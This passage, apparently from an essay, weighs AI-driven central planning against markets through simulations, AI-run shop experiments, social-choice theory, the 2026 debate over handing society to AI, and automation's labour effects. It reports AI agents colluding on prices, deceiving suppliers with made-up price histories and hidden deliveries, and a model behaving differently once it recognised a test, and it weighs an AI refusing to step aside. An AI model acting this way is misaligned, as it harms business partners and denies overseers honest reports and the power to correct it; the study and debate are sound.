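Some evidence comes from large companies that stayed in business. The computer system at Mrs. Fields scheduled the baking and gave each shop instructions on which biscuits to promote and whether to call in extra staff, based on live forecasts of customer numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the co-founder Debbi Fields: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

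Walmart did something similar with a much wider range of goods. From 1987 a private satellite network sent each shop's sales, item by item, to the head office in Bentonville, Arkansas. By 1991 the company had a system called Retail Link that wrote each shop's replenishment orders and shared live data with suppliers. Managers at head office decided what each shop would stock and how much of it. Chains like this have done well against independent shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Central planning may not be the only reason, since big chains can also get better terms from suppliers.

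Walmart differs from a planned economy in more than size, because it can use outside prices, which a planner that owned every supplier and shop would lose. If the chain buys saucepans at $8 each and has to mark them down to $6, its managers know they made a mistake.

Competitors also help companies plan. When a rival sells a better pan, Walmart's buyers can see it and order something similar. A company that plans badly runs out of money. Mrs. Fields made a loss in 1988 and had to close shops, whereas Soviet ministries usually covered the losses of failing factories, often because no other factory made the same thing.

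Companies have a ratchet effect too, since many raise a salesperson's quota after a good year. But a chain can judge a shop against hundreds of similar shops instead of its own past results, and a manager with an unreasonable target can look for another job. A national planner could make the same comparisons, but its managers would have no other employer to go to.

### A planner and a market in the same simulation

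A simulation can compare a planner and a market in the same invented economy, which is impossible with a historical case such as the Soviet Union. Fernández Salguero ran such a comparison in June 2026, using an economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms.

The planner works from demand figures with an average error of about 3.3%. It solves the input-output equations, limits each sector to its capacity and then tries to bring essential sectors up to at least 94% of demand. In the market, the program assigns each firm to a sector at random. Over ten rounds, firms set their output according to their expected margins, cash and reputation, and prices rise where demand exceeds supply. An improved market, the "meta-market", has smoother prices and extra supply equal to 22% of demand instead of 10%. The program adds this extra supply without any firm producing it.

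A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven harms, including unmet essential demand, inequality, corruption, rights violations and price swings. The total loss is

L = Σ wₖcₖ

where cₖ is the size of harm k and wₖ is its weight. People disagree about which harms matter most, so the program repeats the scoring with 25 random sets of weights. A lower loss is better.

| Simulated worlds | Planner | Market | Improved market |
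|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held-out worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat both markets in every world. Fernández Salguero also had the program search for disruptions under which the improved market would beat the planner, and it found none. The closest case was a supply shortage, where the planner's loss was 0.237 and the improved market's was 0.318. But the search was shallow, taking only eighteen steps through combinations of ten kinds of disruption.

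Taken at face value, these are lopsided results in favour of planning. Fernández Salguero argues that they show no such thing, and the reasons are convincing. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors, or about 41%, have no firm at all. This was not bad luck. If 140 firms each land in one of 150 sectors at random, the expected number of empty sectors is

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

In a real market, an empty sector would attract someone seeking a profit, but firms in the simulation cannot move or start up. The planner sets a target for every sector and does not have to build a factory to meet it.

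The two sides also use different technology. The planner uses the input-output table, while the firms never buy inputs from one another, so an ironworks can make iron without coal. This difference could help either side. The scoring is also flawed because it compares a sector's whole output with what final users want, even though other industries need part of that output. In the coal and iron economy, it would count all 80 tonnes of iron as available to households, when the mines and the ironworks use 50 of them.

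In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% in the market and 67% in the improved market. This gap may come from the planner's explicit instruction to protect essential sectors and have little to do with planning itself. The scoring also gives extra weight to protecting those sectors, and neither market has emergency reserves, rationing or public purchasing, all of which real market economies use in a crisis.

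The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero. The search for weak points gives such violations a heavy weight, but the resulting penalty is always zero, so the search could never find an abusive planner. For anyone worried about a single optimiser, this is probably the most serious omission.

The held-out worlds are less of a new test than their name suggests, because four of the five types had already appeared in training and the fifth differed mainly in having higher demand in some sectors. The 100 additional worlds came from the same generator, so they repeat the same advantages. None of the worlds requires anyone to think of a new product, so the simulation does not test the argument about undiscovered knowledge.

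One experiment within the simulation is relevant to the ratchet effect. Participants overstated their needs by 15% to 140%, and an audit penalised reports that were too far from its own estimate. The audit caught 91% of the exaggerations, and lying left participants worse off on average. But the audit's estimate was designed to be close to the truth, and nobody could tamper with it. Soviet managers, by contrast, controlled much of the evidence an auditor would have needed.

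The firmest result is that computers can do the arithmetic of planning quickly, as Lange claimed in 1967. The program ran ninety rounds of input-output calculations in about 0.008 seconds for 2,600 sectors, which is more than the number of material balances Gosplan drew up.

### AI agents as shopkeepers

Tests in which AI agents run small businesses are closer to Hayek's argument about scattered local knowledge, because some of the customers are real people who can refuse to buy. Claudius, the version of Claude that ran Anthropic's small shop in 2025, did so badly at first that Anthropic said it would not hire it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to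 look up prices and delivery times before making an offer.

The set-up was still easy to fool. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested it in their newsroom, the agents started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Models have improved since then, at least in simulation. Andon Labs, the start-up that helped Anthropic with the shop, gives models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a year to make money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The $63,000 is not an actual person's score, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

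The scores may also be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, ranked only twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper behind it. It treated suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints as possible traps, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may reflect its behaviour in a test more than its ability to run a shop.

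Real shops have done worse. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, and five months later $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found an odd mix of goods, no other customers and revenue far below the cost of running the AI. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

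A clerk at the shop said it was almost as if he ran the place alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him several times to remove it. These are small examples of the local knowledge that a central planner lacks.

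Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona oversees nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. The café opened in mid-April 2026 and by May had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Much of the money had gone on one-off costs, so the loss was only weak evidence that the café was doing badly. The evidence was stronger by November, when the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, noted that the AI often cost as much as the day's sales or more.

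The newest test gave agents more freedom. Three leading models each started five online businesses that they devised themselves, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of the 77 hours. A service selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it had spent very little. Three days is too short a time to judge a new business, and many people would have lost money too. Ranking by profit over so short a period also rewards doing nothing, which is a problem with the objective function more than with the model.

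The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café are two experiments by one company, and an experienced shopkeeper might have failed with either, so they don't prove that AI can't run a business. Still, agents have so far had trouble making decisions about products, staff and prices for one shop, and planning a country would mean making thousands of them at once.

### One boss or several agents

In its second phase, Anthropic also ran a small test of central direction by putting another agent above Claudius as chief executive, with the power to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too. Anthropic thinks the business may have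 improved in spite of its chief executive.

Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots. In a correlated failure within one company, neither noticed that a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price would break a 1958 US law until a staff member pointed it out. Another agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work. Andon Labs divides work similarly in its shops and cafés, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026).

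It isn't clear that teams of language models do better than one good agent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research from 2025 in which such teams often failed to beat a strong single agent and sometimes reduced accuracy. They count this in favour of centralisation. However, the models were much weaker than today's, and a team's poor answers to questions are weak evidence about how to organise an economy.

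Other tests have no boss at all. In September 2026 Andon Labs ran three models first alone and then as competitors with machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances:

| Model | Alone | Competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

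All three earned less when they competed, as one would expect of rival shops. A single agent running all three machines would have had no reason to undercut itself, so it might have earned more, but customers might have paid more. In a test with other models a month earlier, the competitors tried to agree on prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

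The September models did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories for bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. These agents were trying to make money for themselves, and a planner might train its own agents to report honestly. But if it rewarded them for beating their targets, they would have much the same reason to hide spare capacity as Soviet managers had.

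## What a governing AI would aim at, and who would decide

Even with honest reports from foremen, working sensors and accurate data on what households want, a planner can't draw up a plan without an objective function, and people disagree about what that should be. Fernández Salguero avoided settling the disagreement by scoring simulated economies under 25 random sets of weights. That works in a simulation, but a country can carry out only one plan at a time.

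### Two plans for one dairy

In the earlier example, the planner wants to close a town's dairy. Under plan X, the dairy closes and the milk goes to the distant plant. City households get cheaper milk and score 10 on a well-being scale, while the townspeople score 2. Under plan Y, the dairy stays open and both groups score 5. The groups are the same size, and for now everyone accepts the scores.

| Way of scoring | Plan X (10 and 2) | Plan Y (5 and 5) | Better plan |
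|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 | X |
| Product | 20 | 25 | Y |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | Y |

All of these have serious defenders. Utilitarians use the sum because they think a gain counts the same whoever gets it. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, and it gives more weight to whoever has less. Under plan X, one more point for the townspeople would raise the product by 10, while one more for the city would raise it by 2. The minimum counts only the worst-off group, an idea economists took from the philosopher John Rawls.

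Economists often put the three into one formula:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

Here uᵢ is the score of group i, and ε measures how strongly the planner dislikes inequality. At ε = 0, W is the sum of the scores. As ε approaches 1, the formula ranks plans as the product of the scores does, and at very high values it ranks them by the lowest score. For the two dairy plans, the preferred plan changes at an ε of about 0.65, so a ministry that sets ε at 0.6 closes the dairy and one that sets it at 0.7 keeps it open. Data about milk cannot show that either value is wrong.

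The scores also depend on choices, which can change which plan comes out ahead even when nothing changes in the town or the city. If a statistician decides that the city's scale is too generous and halves it, the sums become 7 for plan X and 7.5 for plan Y, so keeping the dairy now has the higher sum. If another statistician puts the zero in a different place and adds 10 to every original score, the products become 240 and 225, so closing it now has the higher product.

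AI could still narrow the disagreement. Some people who support plan X may be wrong about how many jobs the dairy provides, and a good forecast could change their minds. But two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much the town's loss should count against the city's gain.

### Asking people to rank the options

A government that didn't want to pick ε itself could ask people to rank the options and have the AI combine the rankings. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a limit. He asked for a method that meets these conditions:

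- It accepts any rankings that people submit, and always produces one consistent ranking for society.
- If everybody prefers A to B, society's ranking puts A above B.
- Society's order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and at least three options, no method meets all four.

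Majority voting can fail because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three regions rank a hospital, a railway and a tax cut. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them railway, tax cut, hospital, and the third ranks them tax cut, hospital, railway. Two regions prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Whichever option the AI picks, a majority would prefer another.

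Awarding points avoids the circles but breaks the condition about option C. Suppose each of five regions gives 2 points to its favourite and 1 to its second choice. Three regions rank the options hospital, railway, tax cut, and two rank them railway, tax cut, hospital. The railway wins with 7 points to the hospital's 6. If those two regions then move the tax cut to last place, the hospital wins by 8 to 7, even though no region has changed its ranking of the hospital against the railway.

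A points system can also reward lying. In the original vote, the three regions that want the hospital could falsely rank the railway last. That would cut the railway to 4 points, and the hospital would win with 6. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any method of picking one winner without chance, where three or more options can win, will sometimes reward a false ranking unless one person decides everything.

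Arrow's theorem is compatible with meaningful collective choice and with some objectives being better than others. Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. It also works when opinions fall along a line, as they may with the size of a hospital budget, if each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats any other amount in a majority vote.

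More importantly for a planner, the theorem covers only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. The scores of 10, 2 and 5 do, so the theorem doesn't apply to the sum, the product or the minimum. But somebody then has to decide that a 5 in the town means the same as a 5 in the city.

Arrow's theorem doesn't count against AI in particular, since parliaments face the same limit. They deal with it by being inconsistent, as when one parliament closes the dairy and the next subsidises it. A single optimiser with a fixed objective function would be more consistent, but only because somebody had already settled the questions that parliaments keep reopening. A government could also have the planner adopt one minister's preferences, which would meet all of Arrow's conditions except the last, which rules out a dictator.

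### Rewarding people for the measure

Even an index that everyone agreed on would not stay reliable, because people react to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but argues that planning a whole economy faces serious problems, including choosing the objective, getting people to report truthfully, and preventing them from gaming the measures.

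Suppose the welfare index counts recoveries in hospital, with extra credit for severe cases. A hospital has 100 staff hours a week. Each hour of treatment adds 1 point to patients' health and 1 point to the index. Staff can also spend hours on paperwork, recording mild cases as severe ones. With g hours of this, they add 10√g points to the index and nothing to anyone's health. As long as nothing depends on the index, they spend all 100 hours on treatment, and health and the index both stand at 100. Then the ministry ties the hospital's budget to the index, and the hospital maximises

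(100 − g) + 10√g

The best choice is g = 25, which means the staff spend a quarter of their time on the wrong thing. Health falls to 75, but the ministry sees a 25% improvement because the index rises to 125. The staff still work as hard as ever, unlike Soviet managers caught in the ratchet effect, who produced less than they could.

A measure can also mislead when everyone is honest. Suppose every plan the AI considers is really worth 50 points, but its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking of ten plans will seem to be worth about 58 on average. With 1,000 plans the figure is about 66, and with a million, about 74. The more plans the AI compares, the more likely it is to pick one because of an error in that plan's favour.

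A careful planner can correct for random errors if it knows roughly how large they are. It is harder to correct for something the index leaves out, such as how much the townspeople would miss having a dairy. AI would probably be better than human auditors at spotting the hospital's false records, and a ministry could use several measures and change them from time to time. But if the ministry judges the AI by the same index, the AI has much the same reason as the hospital to leave the false records uncorrected.

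### A planner with the facts and a different aim

All of this assumes that whoever sets the objective means well. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu considered the hope that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. Even if AI could do all the market's data collection and calculation, which he called a very big if, he thought the concentration of power would be a major concern. His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocations.

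Acemoglu's main point holds because the Soviet leadership knew that people were starving, and the state kept exporting grain. Historians still dispute Stalin's motives and the accuracy of the harvest figures he saw.

If the city's score in the dairy example has a weight of w and the town's has a weight of 1 − w, plan X scores 8w + 2 and plan Y scores 5, so plan X wins whenever w is above 3/8. Stalin's policy was close to w = 1, where a planner doesn't care whether the town gets 2 or nothing. Better information makes such a planner more dangerous, because the planner can then find grain that villagers have hidden. Hayek saw scattered knowledge as a reason planning works badly, but it also gives people some protection from a ruler like this.

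Acemoglu also worried that decisions could become centralised without a dictator. A few companies were leading the development of AI, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He concluded that keeping decisions decentralised might require more regulation, although people have long used Hayek's arguments to oppose regulation.

AI companies have made some attempts to consult the public about their models' values. Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask around 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that sets out the values its model Claude should have. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice. Wider consultation would help with that, but people can reach a consensus on something bad or trivial,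 as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* notes in discussing the Pope's encyclical on AI.

Some scholars think it is a mistake to ask what a governing AI would want. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people, and call it a category error to see them as future agents with their own motives. On that view, one should ask which people would use the AI to govern which others. This fits the case of a dictator like Stalin ruling with better data, but it leaves out an AI that sets its own direction, which some people in the industry now discuss as a serious option.

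### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses people and takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he called this a silent consensus because people shared the intuition that it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he said he despised it. In November he published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture that gives his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

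Ball's evidence was that believers in the consensus would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more joblessness and loss of human influence than it has. This is a fair point about their forecasting, but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could run a company or a ministry better than people. Ball seemed to see this, as he said many founding ideas of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors.

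At the end of October Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that some decisions must never be delegated. In the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave the people they harm facing a faceless entity. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always have "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to the English version reprinted in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Informed oversight is a demanding standard, and a planning board that accepted 400 recommendations without being able to recognise a bad one would fail it, even if every member had signed every page.

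In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro reports. He also said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all human control would be a terrible sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

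Neither man named Anthropic, but the news site Axios connected the remarks to it on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

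Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination for greater safety or efficiency. In his view, Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

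Observers disagree about the denial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample was an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Mowshowitz doubted had received full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. But Jan Leike, a prominent researcher at the company, has disavowed the silent consensus.

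There is little firm evidence about how common the view is. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo writes in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, so this is an impression and not a survey. All the executives also sell competing products, and Anthropic's shares had been publicly traded for about a week.

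Amodei's distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. His three examples are easy because each has a narrow objective and somebody who can refuse the result. An AI that drafted a national budget nobody could refuse would be governing, even though that task, like his examples, has a beginning and an end. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described, as a possibility rather than a plan, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. An AI with that job would be choosing between plans X and Y every day, which is governing on almost any definition.

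Building better AI is another borderline case. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

It is also unclear how much human oversight the Pope's rule requires. Driving affects human life, so the rule might require a person to oversee a self-driving car at every junction. If it only requires a regulator to approve the cars, monitor accident figures and take the cars off the road when necessary, Leo and Amodei could probably agree about driving. They would disagree more if "turn it over" meant that nobody kept the power to withdraw approval.

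### If the AI decides better

The best argument for handing decisions to AI starts from driving. Suppose human drivers kill eight people for every billion kilometres and AI kills two. Then for every billion kilometres that people insist on driving themselves, six more people die, many of them pedestrians and passengers who had no say. Mills summarises Amodei and others as reasoning that if AI also came to cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

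But driving is unusually easy to judge. Nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash, and a regulator can count the deaths, compare human and AI drivers on the same roads, and quickly ban a bad model. In the dairy case, people have no agreed measure of whether the AI did better, because that depends on whose outcomes count for how much. A country also can't run both plans side by side to compare them.

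A defender of handover can give a stronger example than driving. A very capable AI might find a plan Z that gives the city 12 and the town 7. Both groups would prefer Z to plans X and Y, and it ranks first by sum, product and minimum, so people can see that it is an improvement without settling a philosophical argument. Real governments often miss plans like this, so the gain could be very large.

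But people could get plan Z by voting for it, with the AI as adviser. And an AI that can find plan Z may also find a plan that gives the city 18 and the town 4. That plan has a higher sum than plan Z but a lower product and minimum, so the old disagreement returns. It is much better to have that disagreement at a higher level of wealth, but somebody still has to choose between the plans.

Defenders of handover might answer that voting on advice nobody can understand is a slow formality. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal, because betting on AI has been the best predictor of success. This may well be right, but an argument that handover is hard to avoid gives the losing group no reason to accept the result.

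The writer Scott Alexander has described a version in which nobody writes an objective. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction for humanity. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could determine whether an AI was fully aligned. The AI would also still need some way to rank competing plans. The people affected might get a kinder decision than any ministry would make, but they would have no say in it.

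### If people can't take the decision back

The best case against handover is that people are entitled to a share in making the government decisions they have to live under, even if an AI would make those decisions well. According to Castro, Amodei himself used this argument, comparing the question to old debates about autocracy and saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

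One reply is that people could consent to being governed by an AI. Voters already accept decisions by judges and central bankers they did not elect, and a country could hold a referendum on giving an AI similar powers. A vote might well make a limited handover legitimate. But a central bank works under a law that the next parliament can change. If the AI had the final say over everything, including elections and its own powers, today's voters would be binding people not yet born, an extreme case of lock-in.

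Being able to reverse a handover can matter more than the odds that it goes well. Suppose an AI government has a 90% chance of being good, which raises welfare by 10 points a year compared with human government, and a 10% chance of being terrible, which lowers it by 100 points a year. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 point a year, so a permanent handover loses 50 points over 50 years. If people could end the handover after one year if it was going badly, the average would be −1 in the first year and 9 in each of the other 49, a total gain of 440 points. This assumes that people can recognise bad government within a year and that the AI will then step aside, but a bad AI would have reasons to prevent both.

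A harder argument for the critics to answer is Mowshowitz's view that every alternative to handover they propose is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for instance, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He accepts that the current path won't achieve this. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

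Someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Few people would choose to die for the sake of legitimacy if those were the only two options, but the argument takes superintelligence as given, and Lovely objects to that assumption. He argues that a legitimate process would start with whether to build the technology at all, and nobody has voted on that. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely contrasts this with Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

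## How AI takes over jobs, and what the employment data show

When the town's insurer began settling claims with AI, it only compared the cost of a clerk with the cost of software, one piece of work at a time, and nobody voted on a handover. Economists often analyse such decisions with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Task automation* means that a machine takes over some or all of those tasks.

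### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the model, automation affects the demand for labour in three ways. It displaces people, because each claim takes fewer hours of human work. It also makes claims cheaper to settle, so the insurer can cut its prices. Lower prices let it sell more policies and leave its customers with more money to spend on other things, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Finally, firms create new tasks, such as inspecting cellars before a flood, and people may do some of these better than machines.

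Suppose an insurer's 100 clerks settle 60,000 claims a year, and AI starts doing 40% of the labour in each claim. The insurer then needs only 60 clerks. To keep all 100 busy, it would have to settle 100,000 claims, about 67% more than before. In general, if AI takes a share s of the labour in a product, output has to grow by s / (1 − s) to keep employment constant.

| Share of labour that AI takes | Growth in output that keeps employment level |
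|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

Whether customers will buy that much more depends on how far the price falls and how strongly they respond. If wages were the insurer's only cost and the AI were free, the price could fall by 40%. Sales would then rise by the required 67% if the elasticity of demand were 1, which roughly means that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. If the AI instead costs a quarter as much as the labour it replaces, the price falls by only 30%, and the elasticity would have to be 1.4. If wages are also only half of the insurer's costs, the price falls by 15% and the elasticity would have to be 3.1, which is high for insurance. One insurer might still grow that much by taking customers from its rivals, but the rivals would then need fewer clerks.

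The clerks are therefore worst off when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it takes as much of their work as a much cheaper AI would but hardly lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies.

New tasks reduce how much output must grow to keep employment level. If the cellar inspections bring back 15% of the original labour per claim, output has to grow by only 33%. New tasks have had a large effect on employment in the past. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. It is less certain that people will get the next set of new tasks, because a general-purpose AI, unlike a weaving machine, might do many of them from the first day.

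The example covers only one product, and a clerk who leaves the insurer may find work at a café where the insurer's customers now spend their savings. Employment can therefore fall at the insurer while staying steady in the country as a whole. The effect on the clerk depends on how long the move takes and what the café pays.

### If AI can do nearly every task

Café work is less of a refuge if AI can do it too. Economists have started to model this case, and they disagree more about wages than about labour's share of income.

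In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which AI automates increasingly complex tasks. Wages depend on whether automation takes tasks away from people faster than investment in more machines raises the value of the work people still do. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can fall before then if automation outpaces investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

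Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, meaning work without which growth would stall. People may keep doing some of the other work. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If an hour of a clerk's work takes $6 worth of computing, no employer will pay much more than $6 for it. That limit could be high if computing stays scarce and has valuable uses elsewhere, so Restrepo's result does not by itself mean that workers become poor.

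In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because output grows with the stock of computing and the wage ceiling does not keep up. Suppose national output grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages double from 60 to 120. Labour's share of output then falls from 60% to 12%, and the other 88% goes to the owners of computers and other capital. Workers could also lose political influence, though the situation would be different in a country where everybody owned some of the computers.

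In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2025) model a less complete change, in which AI learns from the workers who use it. It first makes them more productive, then displaces them if they and their employer cannot agree on a new wage. The model has three possible outcomes: no AI, some AI with higher unemployment, and AI that improves without limit while employment hardly changes.

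### What payroll records show

Most employment studies first rank occupations by their *exposure* to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or already does. They then compare trends in more and less exposed occupations, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. Exposure describes the work rather than what any employer has done, so a firm with highly exposed jobs may not use AI at all.

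The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that were in the records throughout.

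The revision leads with a simpler calculation. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 16%, which comes from a different method. By the new method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

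Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%, not 19%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth grew by 4%.

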